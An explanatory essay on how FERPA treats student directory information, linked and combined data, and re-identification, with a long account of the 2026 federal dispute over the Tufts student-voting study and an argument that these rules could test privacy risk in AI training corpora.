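# FERPA's rules on combined student data as a test for privacy risk in AI training data

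## Student records and directory information under FERPA

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) is a United States federal law on the privacy of student records. It gives parents the right to see their children's records and to refuse most disclosures of them, and those rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college. The law makes a large exception for "directory information", such as names, majors and team rosters, which a school may publish without anyone's consent.

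That exception is narrower when facts are combined. A school may not release directory information linked to protected facts (the linking rule), and facts without a name can be protected if together they identify one student. Developers of large language models face a similar problem because they train on huge collections of text in which most single records look harmless. Rules written for student files might serve as a test for privacy risk in such collections, but this is an open argument, not existing legal doctrine.

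### Whom the law binds, and how

FERPA applies to schools that take funds from any program administered by the Secretary of Education. Its first subsection in the U.S. Code (2023) is headed "Conditions for availability of funds to educational agencies or institutions". These funds include grants, contracts, and the Pell Grants and federal loans that students use to pay their fees. Most private colleges are covered because of this student aid. If any part of an institution receives funds, the whole institution must comply, so a federal education grant to a university's medical school also binds its athletics department. A private elementary school that takes no such money is not covered. The detailed rules are in Part 99 of Title 34 of the federal regulations, which the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* page reproduces in full.

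FERPA protects education records, which must meet two requirements. According to the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulations, the record must relate directly to a student, and the school or someone acting for it must maintain it. The definition excludes several kinds of document, including a teacher's private memory aids, campus police files and alumni records unrelated to the person's time as a student. Cole (2021), in *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*, a legal analysis for Congress, illustrates the second requirement with the Supreme Court case *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002). Parents had objected to pupils marking one another's papers and calling out the grades. The Court held that such grades are not education records, at least until the teacher writes them down, because "maintain" suggests keeping records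 in a filing cabinet in a records room or in a permanent secure database.

FERPA protects a fact only as part of a record. Cole notes that a teacher who overhears a student make a threat may repeat it, because the teacher heard it firsthand and did not get it from a file. A local reporter who learns of a suspension from the student's friends may print it, but the school office usually needs consent to release the same fact from its records.

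The regulations define disclosure as giving any outside party access to personally identifiable information (PII) from an education record, whether orally, in writing or electronically. By default, a school must first obtain signed and dated written consent that specifies the records, the purpose and the recipients. The many exceptions include sharing records with school officials who have a legitimate educational interest, with certain researchers, and with people who need to know in an emergency. Schools may also release records after removing all PII, as well as directory information.

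The Department of Education enforces FERPA. A parent or adult student has 180 days to complain to its privacy office, which can also open an investigation without a complaint. If the office finds that a school's policy or practice broke the rules, it tells the school what to change and gives it a reasonable time to do so. After that, the Secretary can withhold payments, issue a cease-and-desist order or end the school's eligibility for funds, and the Justice Department can sue. When commenters on a set of amendments asked for fines and prison terms, the U.S. Department of Education (2011) replied that it had no statutory power to impose either. The Department also cannot force an outside party to surrender records, but it can forbid a school to give that party any more PII from education records for at least five years. The withdrawal of funds seems to be mostly a threat. The Student Press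 Law Center's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (1974)*, an undated page from a group that advises student journalists, says that no school has ever lost funding this way.

Students cannot enforce FERPA by suing. In *Gonzaga University and Roberta S. League, Petitioners v. John Doe* (Rehnquist, 2002), the Supreme Court held that a student could not claim damages from a private university for a breach of FERPA under Section 1983, a civil rights statute dating from 1871. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that FERPA's provisions are addressed to the Secretary of Education, a focus "two steps removed from the interests of individual students and parents" (quoted in Education Week, 2002). Four justices joined his opinion, two agreed only with the result, and two dissented. A student harmed by a disclosure may still have a claim under another law, but the only remedy FERPA itself offers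 is a complaint to the Department of Education.

### Two overlapping definitions

The regulations define PII in seven lettered paragraphs and directory information by a general standard with a list of examples. The two definitions have much in common.

| Paragraph of the PII definition | What it covers | Is it among the directory examples? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The student's name | Yes |
| (b) | Names of parents and other family members | No |
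| (c) | The address of the student or the family | The student's address is |
| (d) | Personal identifiers: Social Security number, student number, biometric record | Social Security numbers never; student numbers only if the number alone cannot open education records |
| (e) | Other indirect identifiers, such as date of birth, place of birth and mother's maiden name | Date and place of birth are; the maiden name is not |
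| (f) | Other information, alone or in combination, linked or linkable to one student, if it would let a reasonable person in the school community with no personal knowledge of the circumstances identify that student with reasonable certainty | Some of it, such as a major or a sport |
| (g) | Anything requested by a person who, the school reasonably believes, knows whom the record concerns | Not a type of fact; it depends on who is asking |

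Paragraphs (a) to (e) list kinds of fact that a clerk could check for. Paragraph (f) requires judgment about what other people could work out, and (g) about what the person requesting the information already knows.

Directory information is information in an education record that "would not generally be considered harmful or an invasion of privacy if disclosed". Besides the items in the table, the examples include telephone number, email address, photograph, grade level, enrollment status, dates of attendance, degrees and awards, the last school attended, and athletic team members' weight and height. "Dates of attendance" means a semester or an academic year, not daily attendance records. Photographs are listed, but a record of facial characteristics that a machine could use to recognize someone is a biometric record under paragraph (d).

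A student's name is PII, but a school may publish it because it is also directory information. PII is information that identifies a student, and directory information is the kind that usually does no harm when published. FERPA's consent rule makes an exception for directory information but still applies to non-directory information, which includes grades, test scores and disciplinary files.

Because of the word "generally," that definition applies to types of information and makes no allowance for the particular student whose address or photograph is disclosed. In 2011, one commenter asked the U.S. Department of Education to take addresses, telephone numbers and birth dates off the list because they help identity thieves, and another asked it to exclude the addresses of homeless students. The Department agreed that some items might make identity theft easier, but answered that those items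 had been in the statute since 1974 and only Congress could remove them. The list is a guideline, and each school decides which items, if any, to designate.

### Notice, opt-out and release

Before releasing directory information about current students, a school must give public notice of the types of information it has designated, the right of a parent or adult student to refuse, and the deadline for refusing in writing. If no one refuses by the deadline, the school may release the information. The school can skip the notice for former students, but it must continue to honor any refusal made while the student was enrolled. Even after a refusal, the school can use the student's name and institutional email address within a class and require an ID badge.

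The regulations allow parents or eligible students to refuse disclosure of "any or all" of the designated types of information, but in practice the choice is often all or nothing. In 2011 the Department of Education believed that most schools lacked the administrative capacity to track partial refusals, and it had advised them that they didn't have to offer that option. Under an all-or-nothing policy, a student who wants to keep a home address private is also left off the published honor roll and out of the printed theater program.

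Since the 2011 amendments, the regulations have expressly allowed schools to adopt a limited directory information policy. A school can state in its notice that it will release directory information only to certain parties, only for certain purposes, or both, and it must then follow that policy. For example, it might give the information to the yearbook company but not to marketers. Press advocates objected that schools would use such policies to punish unfriendly newspapers. Others expected the change to have less effect, because FERPA permits schools to release directory information but doesn't require it, while many state open-records laws require public bodies to release anything that no other law forbids them to release. One commenter argued that a limited policy would be useless to a public school in such a state.

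FERPA places almost no conditions on recipients of directory information. Someone who receives other PII under an exception may ordinarily use it only for the purpose of the disclosure and may not pass it on without consent. Neither restriction applies to directory information, and schools do not have to record who asked for it. Commenters raised this gap in 2011, but the U.S. Department of Education declined to close it. The Department reasoned that directory information is by nature meant for sharing and that it would be "virtually impossible" to control how people share the contents of a yearbook. It suggested that schools with limited policies consider non-disclosure agreements, but conceded that nobody can attach one to a sports program. FERPA therefore protects directory information almost entirely at the point of release, so a school choosing what to designate is also deciding what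 will be available for every later use, including unforeseen ones.

### Three meanings of the mosaic effect

The danger in such later uses is usually called the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that each seem harmless disclose something sensitive when combined. Nextgov's *Data.gov Plus Facebook Could Cause Privacy Concerns* (2011) described it as a term mostly from national and corporate security, which Vivek Kundra, then the federal chief information officer, was applying to the release of government datasets in an age of social media. *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (Young, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum to federal agencies, defined it as the risk that a dataset will compromise a protected interest, such as privacy, when combined with other available information. The memorandum requires agencies to check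 for this risk against public data "in any medium and from any source" before they publish, but it does not bind schools.

People use the phrase to mean at least three different things, and an example helps distinguish them. Suppose a university posts a rowing roster that lists Dana, a chemistry major from Fairbanks.

*Joining a named record to a new fact.* A second document names the rowers who receive need-based financial aid, including Dana. Dana's name was already public, and combining the documents links it to a sensitive fact.

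If the university releases a table of disciplinary cases with the names removed, and one row describes a chemistry major from Fairbanks, anyone with the roster can identify that student. This is called re-identification. The roster is auxiliary information, meaning anything an observer already knows or can look up. Young's memorandum mainly addresses this case, and it requires agencies to reassess the risk before each new release because the amount of outside information keeps growing.

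Combining public facts can cause harm even when it reveals no secret and identifies no one in an anonymous record. The roster, the campus address list and the team's practice timetable are all online, and each is innocuous on its own. But a stranger can combine them to learn where Dana lives and when Dana walks to the boathouse in the dark. A speaker in Canadian parliamentary proceedings, transcribed on openparliament.ca, described a real app called "Girls Around Me" that merged public Facebook profiles with public check-ins at bars and restaurants from the location service Foursquare.

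Published definitions often don't distinguish these three meanings. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Exploring the Mosaic Effect on HDX Datasets* defines the effect as occurring when linked datasets "reveal significant new information", which fits the financial aid list and the disciplinary table equally well. FERPA's linking rule is closest to the first meaning, and paragraph (f) is closest to the second. The third has no obvious counterpart in FERPA's definitions, since Dana's name, address and sport are all on the directory list.

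### Training corpora and the student facts in them

A training corpus is the collection of text or other records used to train a model. For a large language model, it contains trillions of words, much of it copied from the public web by automated crawlers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this across the whole corpus. The resulting weights contain no separate entry for any one person that could be looked up or deleted, although a model can retain some passages closely enough to reproduce them. Developers usually train the model further on selected examples and on ratings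 of its answers.

Many facts about students enter the corpus from the web. Cole lists the places where schools print directory information, including playbills, athletics programs, yearbooks, graduation programs and honor rolls, and a crawler can copy any of these that a school posts online. Newspapers report scores and scholarships, and students write about themselves. School software is a more limited source. Under Department guidance, a company that runs an online learning tool for a school can receive education records as if it were a school official, but it may use them only for the work the school assigned, so it generally can't sell them or use them for anything else. The company may release data stripped of all PII, such as how long pupils take to finish an exercise. For the same student, a corpus can therefore contain a roster that a school published under the directory exception,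 a news story that never came from an education record, and a vendor's table with the names removed.

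## When linking makes directory information protected

Directory information can lose its exemption when a school links it to protected information. A college may print Dana's name in a commencement program, but it needs Dana's consent to print the same name in a list of students on financial aid. In letters to colleges and notices accompanying its regulations, the Department of Education has identified three ways this can happen. A school can join a directory fact to a protected one, use a protected fact to choose whose directory facts it releases, or use a protected fact to find a student's record and thereby confirm that the fact is true.

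### Joining, selecting and confirming

The linking rule describes joining, which is the simplest case. If a registrar's spreadsheet has columns for name, major and race, the college may release the name and major columns, provided it has designated both as directory information. To release all three, it needs consent from every student listed. In a letter to college presidents about a study of student voting, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) wrote that it had "historically prohibited" schools from disclosing names, addresses and other directory information linked to race, sex or ethnicity.

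Section 99.37 of the regulations sets the conditions for releasing directory information, but the text FindLaw reproduces does not state the linking rule explicitly. The rule follows from FERPA's general requirement of consent. A student's race becomes PII when it appears next to the student's name, and the directory exception does not cover it because a school cannot designate race as directory information. If the registrar deletes the race column, the school can again release the names as directory information. Whether releasing a name requires consent therefore depends on what is released with it.

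A school can also disclose a protected fact without printing it. In 2007, student lenders and other outside groups were asking colleges for student information under freedom-of-information laws. *Releasing Student Information* (2007), a U.S. Department of Education letter numbered GEN-07-05, explains that the federal Freedom of Information Act binds only federal agencies and that FERPA applies whatever the reason for a release. The letter also covers requests for directory information on students who have received financial aid. Such a list would contain only names and addresses, but anyone who read it would know that each person on it had received aid, so the college needs the students' consent to release it.

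Whether a list of directory information is protected depends on the criterion used to select the students. A school may publish a list of chemistry majors because it may publish each student's major anyway. A women's rowing roster is a harder case because its title reveals each rower's sex, which the Department has long held that a school may not designate as directory information. Yet the regulations expressly include participation in sports as directory information, so the school can publish the roster. The 2007 letter does not address a criterion that is itself directory information but reveals a protected fact.

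Confirming is harder to notice, because the school answers a permissible question and states only directory information. Suppose a debt collector sends a university a name and a Social Security number and asks whether the person is enrolled. Enrollment status is directory information, but if a clerk uses the number to find the record and replies that the person is enrolled, the collector also learns that the number is correct.

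The confirmation rule, now section 99.37(e), bars a school from disclosing or confirming directory information without written consent if the school uses a "social security number or other non-directory information", alone or with other data, to help identify the student or the student's records. The U.S. Department of Education introduced the rule in *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008). It reasoned that confirming a fact in an education record discloses that fact, and that a school that searches by a social security number "implicitly confirms" the number. The rule applies even if the requester also supplies the student's name and birth date. Older guidance refers to the rule as 99.37(d), the number the Family Policy Compliance Office (2009), then the Department's privacy office, used when quoting it to colleges.

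The rule governs how the clerk searches, so the university may still tell the collector that the person is enrolled if the clerk ignores the number and finds the record by name, address, birth date, class or graduation year. The university may add that it is not confirming the number, though the Department found no authority in FERPA to require this statement. The Department conceded that a clerk searching a large database may not be able to distinguish between students with common names. It did not expect the rule to harm banks and landlords, since students generally give them written consent, but that consent must also cover the number.

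One commenter feared that refusing a request might itself confirm the number. The Department answered that it does not, and noted that a school may refuse any request for directory information. That answer holds only if the refusal does not depend on whether the number is right. A school that refused only when the number matched would confirm it by refusing. Membership inference relies on the same logic, since an observer uses a model's behavior to work out whether a given record was in its training data.

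The words "other non-directory information" extend the rule beyond Social Security numbers. For example, if an employer asks whether the Dana who failed organic chemistry graduated, and the registrar has records for two Danas, the registrar may not use the grade to choose between them. The rule also applies to outside organizations that confirm enrollment or degrees for a school. The Department's 2008 notice gives the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that keeps enrollment records for colleges, as an example.

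These rules resemble the mosaic effect but are narrower, because they don't create a new class of protected combinations. The protected fact is race in the registrar's spreadsheet, aid status in the lender's list, and the Social Security number in the collector's inquiry. FERPA already required consent to disclose any of these about a named student. The Department identified ways of disclosing them that someone checking only the columns of a release would miss, because the criterion used to select a list or the search that produced an answer can reveal the protected fact.

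### A bundle of directory fields only

A true example of harmless facts becoming harmful in combination must include no protected information. Suppose Dana's university has designated names, home addresses, birth dates and photographs as directory information, and a stranger asks for all four for everyone on the rowing team. With that information, the stranger could recognize Dana on the street, find Dana's home and perhaps pass a bank's identity check over the phone.

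No express rule bars the university from releasing the four fields together. The linking rule doesn't apply, because none of the fields is protected. The 2007 letter doesn't apply either, because team membership is a directory item, so the stranger has given the university no protected fact to confirm. The four fields together are plainly PII, but the directory exception exists to let schools release PII. Section 99.37's conditions on notice, opt-out and limited policies don't depend on how many designated fields a school releases together.

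The Department's advice on the census is close to a test of such a bundle. Every ten years the Census Bureau counts students in dormitories, and some never return the form. The U.S. Department of Education (2020) told colleges that a school official, even a resident assistant, could then complete it with directory information about students who had not opted out. The form covered name, age, date of birth and any other address, and a college could supply whichever of these it had designated as directory information. The form also covered sex, Hispanic origin and race, which a college could not supply. AACRAO, the national association of registrars, strongly urged its members in *2020 census student privacy* to hand over names, addresses and birth dates. Neither the Department nor AACRAO suggested that combining these items made them more sensitive.

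The census is an easy case, because a person who breaks the confidentiality of census answers faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. A marketing company that buys student lists faces no comparable penalty. But the Department based its advice on the directory exception, not on those penalties, and the exception treats a census taker and a marketer the same unless the school has adopted a limited policy.

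The definition of directory information might still exclude the bundle. It covers information that "would not generally be considered harmful" if released, and "information" can refer to four fields together as easily as to one. The regulations expressly exclude Social Security numbers from directory information, but they don't expressly exclude race, ethnicity or sex. The Family Policy Compliance Office based its ban on those three on the "harmful" phrase, and by its own account had given the same advice since at least 1991. The same phrase could in principle exclude a dangerous combination of fields.

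The U.S. Department of Education's treatment of student ID numbers gives this reading some support. The Department used to advise that schools could not publish the numbers, because colleges had traditionally used them both to identify students and to prove their identity. In 2008 it adopted the present test, which depends on whether the number alone can open records. The Department was judging the harm of a field by what a person could do with it. It also recognized that electronic identifiers "may provide greater access and linking to information" than a name does, but it responded by reminding schools to check how they authenticate users and left them free to publish the identifiers.

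The rest of the evidence supports the opposite reading. The census letters of 2009 and 2020 both apply the "harmful" wording to each item separately. Names, addresses and birth dates are also all on the directory list, and a campus directory that printed only one of them would be of little use. Anyone who wanted to ban combining Dana's four fields would have to explain why the ordinary directory is lawful. The Department could perhaps adopt a broader reading, but that would depart from at least three decades of its own advice.

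Because items are considered one at a time, photographs are on the directory list even though they often show what the school may not state in words, such as the student's sex and, less reliably, race. The U.S. Department of Education's 2026 letter lists photographs as possible directory information and, in the same paragraph, gives race and sex as examples of non-directory information. The linking rule covers what a release states, but mostly not what a viewer can infer from it.

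Dana's protection therefore depends mostly on the university choosing to limit what it releases. The Department has issued nonbinding advice that schools minimize the public release of student directories, to make it harder for outsiders to put names to anonymous data. It has also pointed out that a college can share email addresses on campus without giving them to the public.

### A study of student voting

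In 2026 the linking rule became part of a national political dispute. The National Study of Learning, Voting, and Engagement, based at Tufts University, tells colleges what share of their students registered and voted in each federal election. It began in 2013, and more than 1,000 institutions participate. *Education Department Alleges Privacy Violations in Use of Student Voting Data*, an article by the private college association NAICU, reports that the study's data cover more than 10 million students.

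The study does not survey anyone. NSLVE, as the project calls itself, describes a process with four steps:

1. Colleges send enrollment records to the National Student Clearinghouse, as nearly all accredited, degree-granting US colleges do. A college that wants to take part signs a form authorizing the Clearinghouse to use its records for the study.
2. The Clearinghouse works with L2, a company that compiles public voter records, to match students with voters. Those records show whether a person registered and voted, but not for whom.
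3. The Clearinghouse removes names and any other information that would identify individual students.
4. Researchers at Tufts analyze the resulting file, send each college a confidential report and publish national figures.

The National Student Clearinghouse's *About FERPA and PII* explains that the organization can receive directory, non-directory and "blocked" information because it works on the school's behalf, and that it must respect the school's blocks in that work. According to the Department's letter, after the match the Clearinghouse adds to each record some or all of a list of further fields that includes birth year, home zip code, class, major, sex, race, enrollment status and campus. It then removes the identifying details. Before it does, it can connect a student's name with the student's race and with whether the student voted, and the linking rule would forbid releasing that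 record without consent.

Published accounts differ on who performs the match. According to the project's description, the Clearinghouse matches its enrollment records with records from L2. According to CIRCLE's *Update on the U.S. Department of Education Review of NSLVE* (2026), a statement from the Tufts center that runs the study, a "third-party vendor" matches the student data to voting records. *Concerns raised over universities signing over students' private FERPA data*, an article in The College Fix, a conservative higher education news site, describes colleges agreeing to release enrollment data to a voter data company.

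Who sent data to whom matters legally, because FERPA restricts disclosure to outsiders. The Clearinghouse discloses nothing by joining two files on its own computers, so if L2 sent in its voter file and received nothing back, no student record left the Clearinghouse. If the Clearinghouse sent student names and birth dates to L2, it gave student records to a company that sells voter information. Critics assume this is what happened. The College Fix's *Voter company stays silent on whether it deletes private student data* quotes a watchdog report arguing that nobody could verify the vendor's promise to delete student data it did not already have. L2 did not answer the site's questions.

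### The complaint, the letter and the withdrawal

The complaint came from conservative election activists. NPR's *Colleges are trying to boost student voting* (2026) traces it to a report that one of them, Heather Honey, posted in 2023. Honey argued that colleges appeared to violate FERPA by letting the Clearinghouse share enrollment records for the study. She also raised suspicions about Catalist, a Democratic-aligned data firm that used to supply the voter records. In 2025 Honey became a deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. Cleta Mitchell, a Republican election lawyer who took part in Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election, told activists in March 2026 that Honey had sent the report to Education Secretary Linda McMahon. Homeland Security told NPR that Honey was not involved in the Education Department's investigation. The America First Policy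 Institute, a think tank founded by McMahon and other members of the first Trump administration, had also written to the Education Department about the study.

The two sides disagree about the study's purpose as well as its handling of data. Mitchell called efforts to raise student turnout an attempt to "gin up" Democratic votes. When the U.S. Department of Education announced its investigation in a press release on February 5, 2026, it cited reports alleging that identifying data reached political organizations that try to influence elections. McMahon accused the Biden administration of encouraging colleges to use student data to target certain populations. That charge has some basis, since a 2021 toolkit from Biden's Education Department recommended the study as a way "to determine target populations" for voter registration.

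Supporters answer that the study measures only whether students vote. They also trace it to the government itself, since NSLVE cites a federal "call to action" on civic learning from January 2012. In GBH's *Federal Education Department investigates Tufts over independent voter research* (2026), Lynn Pasquerella, president of the American Association of Colleges and Universities, objected that the government was treating nonpartisan research as suspect because it concerned voting. Her association now houses the institute that used to run the study, so she is not wholly detached. NPR reported that many privacy experts were skeptical of the accusations. One of them, Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center, said the Department had historically kept such investigations quiet so that schools would correct problems sooner. She added that FERPA gives the Department ample discretion to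 let the study continue even if it finds violations.

On the day it announced the investigation, the Department also sent college presidents a letter that makes a narrower case than the press release. In it, the Department acknowledges that the voting data do not include anyone's choice of candidate and raises two legal objections, one based on the linking rule. It writes that the matching process "appears to involve combining directory information with non-directory information", which in its view creates records that nobody may disclose without the students' consent.

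The other objection concerns the studies exception, which lets schools share PII without consent with organizations that conduct studies for them. The studies must be for developing, validating or administering predictive tests, administering student aid, or improving instruction. The authorization form for the voting study relied on this exception for any non-directory data. The Department preliminarily concluded that the study did not qualify. It suspected that the form was "a workaround" for sharing data about students who had opted out, as well as data that schools would not normally designate. It advised colleges to wait for the outcome before using the study's reports, warned that those that used data released in 2026 could be found in violation, and noted that it could withhold or recover funds.

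Tufts replied on February 20. In *Update on the U.S. Department of Education Review of NSLVE*, Strong and Cunningham (2026) told participating colleges that the study complied with FERPA by design, that its findings helped to improve instruction, and that its researchers received only anonymized data. Tufts nonetheless agreed to hold back its reports on the 2024 election at the Department's request. The law firm Debevoise's briefing, *Recent Developments Relating to Voting Initiatives on Campuses* (2026), divides the study's defense into three arguments: the match uses only directory information, the studies exception covers any other PII, and the file that reaches Tufts needs no exception because it is de-identified.

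The Clearinghouse withdrew before the Department had ruled on any of this. On February 25, Tufts learned that the Clearinghouse was ending the study's authorization form on thirty days' notice. The Clearinghouse too maintained that it had not broken the law. Pingel (2026), in *AFPI Applauds Termination of National Student Clearinghouse–Tufts Student Voter Data Partnership*, welcomed the decision as a sign that "students are finally being protected". Mitchell credited the decision entirely to Honey and activists in Michigan.

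In late May, The College Fix's *Controversial college voting study partnership dissolved over FERPA privacy concerns* still described the investigation as open. CIRCLE had posted no outcome by late November 2026, and the Department does not appear to have announced one. Colleges therefore went into that year's midterm elections without figures for 2024. For example, they could not tell whether community colleges had caught up with public four-year institutions in student turnout, after the gap shrank from 9 percentage points in 2020 to 3 in 2022. Melissa Michelson, a dean at Menlo College in California, told NPR that if the choice were between the study and students' Pell Grants, the grants would win every time. The threat to funding seems to have been enough to change what colleges do.

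### Which records left the Clearinghouse

The Department's objection about linking holds only if an outsider received a linked record, and its letter does not identify the outsider. The two candidates are the voter-file company and Tufts.

If L2 received student data at all, it may have received only names, addresses and birth dates for matching. These are all directory fields, and no express rule bars disclosing them together. By the Department's own description, the Clearinghouse added race and sex after the match, so L2 need never have seen them. But the directory exception no longer covers even the names of students who had opted out, so the Clearinghouse could send their data to L2 only under another exception. Whether one applies depends on whether a report on voter turnout helps a college to "improve instruction". Tufts can point out that colleges use the reports in classes and in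 planning civic education, but the Department reads this exception narrowly. Unless the Clearinghouse left the opted-out students out of the match, the use of their data seems a stronger objection than the linking.

Debevoise instead read the letter as requiring consent before a college gives the combined information to the Clearinghouse itself. If the Department meant that, the requirement would affect far more than voting, because colleges already send the Clearinghouse directory and non-directory data together, on the understanding that it acts on their behalf.

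Tufts received a file that included race, sex and voting history but no names. The study relies on FERPA's allowance for records stripped of all PII. The Department mentions in its letter that the Clearinghouse de-identifies the files but, as Debevoise noticed, never considers whether this exempts them from the consent rule.

The Department had faced a similar question during the 2020 census. In a letter dated January 14, 2020, it told colleges not to give census takers a student's race or sex without consent. Bricker Graydon's *FERPA and Census 2020*, a law firm's guide for residence-hall staff, notes that the Department revised the letter two weeks later to clarify that colleges could supply de-identified data broken down by race, ethnicity and gender. AACRAO (2020) reported that the two versions caused some confusion. The revision implies that colleges may release data on race and sex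 without consent if the data no longer identify particular students.

That precedent helps Tufts but does not settle the matter, because some de-identified data are much more detailed than others. A table of how many women and men live in a dormitory reveals very little about any of them. The voting study's file can contain a separate row for each student, with campus, birth year, home zip code, major, sex and race. Tufts says that nothing in the file would allow its researchers to identify anyone. But if Dana is the only chemistry major on campus with a Fairbanks zip code, anyone with both the file and the rowing roster could find Dana's row and learn whether Dana voted.

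## When facts without names identify a student

Whether Dana's row in the voting file is PII depends mainly on paragraph (f) of the definition, which covers facts that identify a student without a name. Until 2008 the definition covered characteristics that made a student's identity "easily traceable". The U.S. Department of Education dropped that phrase because it was imprecise and suggested that schools had to protect a record only if the student was easy to identify. Two related provisions also apply. Paragraph (g) covers requests aimed at a particular student, and section 99.31(b)(1) covers releasing records after removing all PII.

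### The phrases of paragraph (f)

The current text in the eCFR covers information that "alone or in combination, is linked or linkable to a specific student", so deleting names is not enough. The Department listed birthplace, race, disability, activities and disciplinary history among the facts that can identify a student, depending on which of them appear together and in how much detail. A nickname alone can be enough if people at the school would generally recognize it. The Department declined commenters' request for a full list of indirect identifiers. The federal health privacy rule, HIPAA, has such a list, and an organization that removes everything on it has met the rule's requirements. FERPA has no equivalent safe harbor, so deleting certain columns doesn't guarantee that a school has complied.

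"Linkable" extends the definition to connections that nobody has made yet. A public directory, an earlier data release or a newspaper story can turn a record without a name into PII. One commenter complained that this could cover almost any fact about a student and asked the Department to consider only the record itself, but the Department refused. Its proposed rule of March 2008 describes a parent who thinks a child's punishment for cheating was too harsh and asks for the redacted records of other students disciplined for cheating that year. Only one other student was disciplined, and her parents have already taken her story to the media. The school must refuse the request because the publicity has made the record identifiable. Journalists' groups objected that such a family has given up any claim to confidentiality, but the Department answered that parents and students generally don't waive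 their FERPA rights by talking to the press.

The person who might identify the student is "a reasonable person in the school community", whom the Department described as a hypothetical, rational, prudent, average individual. The draft had said "school or its community", and commenters could not tell which group counted. The Department chose the narrower one. In its example, everyone at a high school knows which student brought a gun to class last month, but hardly anyone in town does. The district may not disclose that it suspended a high school student for bringing a gun to class, because people at the school would know who it was. The narrower group protects students more, because the Department presumes that its members also know whatever people in the town, the state and the wider world know.

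The test excludes people with "personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances." This is why a teacher can post grades under codes that only the teacher and each student know. The exclusion has a harsher effect in another of the Department's examples, in which a school suspends its only HIV-positive student. The school may announce that it suspended an HIV-positive student only if the school community doesn't generally know who that student is, or even that there is one. A friend who knows the diagnosis would then learn of the suspension, and FERPA permits that. Everyone else would learn that the school has an HIV-positive student, so the school presumably could not make a second such announcement about the same person.

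The last phrase, "with reasonable certainty", has no numerical threshold. According to the 2008 proposal, schools cannot eliminate the risk of disclosure without making the data useless, so they must balance risk against usefulness and keep the risk "very low". But an observer's certainty is different from a school's risk. If a row fits Dana and one other student, an observer who guesses has a 50 percent chance of being right. That is probably not reasonable certainty, but few people would call the risk very low.

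### Requests aimed at one person

Paragraph (g) can protect a record because of who requests it. If a neighbor asks for the disciplinary report on a named student, blacking out the name does not hide whose report it is. The U.S. Department of Education calls redaction in such cases a "useless formality". Paragraph (f) would not cover this request, because its test excludes what one requester knows.

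A requester can also target a student without naming them. In one example from the proposed rule on GovInfo, a candidate for local office who graduated from a university in 1978 is rumored to have plagiarized other students' work. A reporter asks the university for the redacted disciplinary records of everyone in the class of 1978 it punished for plagiarism. The university may not release them. In another example, a newspaper has reported that a prominent high school athlete is under investigation for drug use, and its reporter then asks the school for redacted records of all drug discipline among athletes since that month. The school must refuse this request too.

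Two commenters objected to the candidate example, arguing that confirming that the university had disciplined one unnamed student in 1978 would not show that the student was the candidate. The Student Press Law Center warned, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *SPLC Urges Education Department to Reconsider Proposed FERPA Rules* (2008), that the draft would force schools to reject requests even for anonymous figures, such as the number of penalties for plagiarism. The Department answered, correctly, that FERPA gives journalists no right to student records, whether about school accountability or the misconduct of candidates, but this doesn't address the commenters' point about identification. The redacted files might reveal little about the candidate if the university had punished thirty members of the class, but they would come close to confirming the rumor if it had punished only one.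 A reply that no such files existed would clear the candidate. The example bars the release but doesn't give the number of students punished.

In the final rule, the Department tried to make paragraph (g) easier to apply. A school does not have to investigate requesters or guess their motives, and can rely on what is obvious from the request or what the requester volunteers. The Department also deleted a condition that the requester have "direct, personal" knowledge, so paragraph (g) now applies if the school reasonably believes the requester knows the student's identity. Some commenters disliked that the same record can be public for one requester and confidential for another.

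The final rule's example of a schoolyard fight shows why that may be unavoidable. A witness states that John hit Michael with Michael's own backpack, and that John punched Steven and took his gloves. Michael's parents are allowed to read the sentence about the backpack because it concerns their son. They cannot see any part of the sentence about Steven, even with the names removed, because Michael has probably told them who else was in the fight, whereas a stranger might not learn who was involved from the same redacted sentence.

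### Three tables and one student

Section 99.31(b)(1) lets a school release records without consent once it has removed all PII and reasonably determined that nobody can identify a student from what remains. In deciding this, the school must consider whether someone could identify a student "through single or multiple releases" and take into account "other reasonably available information" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022; Oregon Department of Justice, 2025). Anyone who received the records from the school must meet the same standard before releasing them further.

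Commenters had asked why this was necessary when paragraph (f) already covered combinations. The U.S. Department of Education replied that paragraph (f) does not address the risk from several releases, and it gave an example in which three statistical tables together identify one student. A school reports that one of its 100 Hispanic girls did not graduate. Nobody can tell from this which girl it was. But the school also publishes three tables:

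1. A table of special education enrollment by ethnicity and grade shows one Hispanic girl in twelfth grade. People at the school may know who she is, because they see which classes she attends.
2. A table of graduation by special education status shows that the Hispanic girl who did not graduate was in special education. Only one girl in the twelfth grade fits, so anyone who recognized her in the first table now knows that she did not graduate.
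3. A table of graduation by English proficiency shows that the same girl was an English learner. This gives people from her language classes another way to recognize her, and it tells everyone else something new about her.

The second step narrows the candidates from 100 to one, assuming the girl who did not graduate was in twelfth grade. No table contains a name. People at the school can supply the name from what they see for themselves, and the tables add the information the school was supposed to protect.

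Larger counts don't necessarily solve the problem. The Department extended the example to two girls who did not graduate, one with a learning disability and the other with an intellectual disability. Each knows her own diagnosis, so she can work out the other's from the tables by elimination. Another version adds a third girl, an English learner who is not in special education. She learns that the other two are, but not which of them has which disability, while those two can still work out each other's diagnosis. A school that suppressed every count below two, or even below three, would not always prevent these disclosures.

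This is hard to reconcile with the HIV example, where the Department disregarded a friend's special knowledge of a diagnosis. Here it counts each girl's private knowledge about herself. The difference may be that section 99.31(b)(1) refers to available information without excluding personal knowledge, but the Department doesn't draw that distinction.

A table can also reveal protected facts even when none of its counts are small. If a school reports that every student in a subgroup scored at the same level, it has published each member's result. The Department's guidance on school report cards suggests writing "more than 95 percent" instead.

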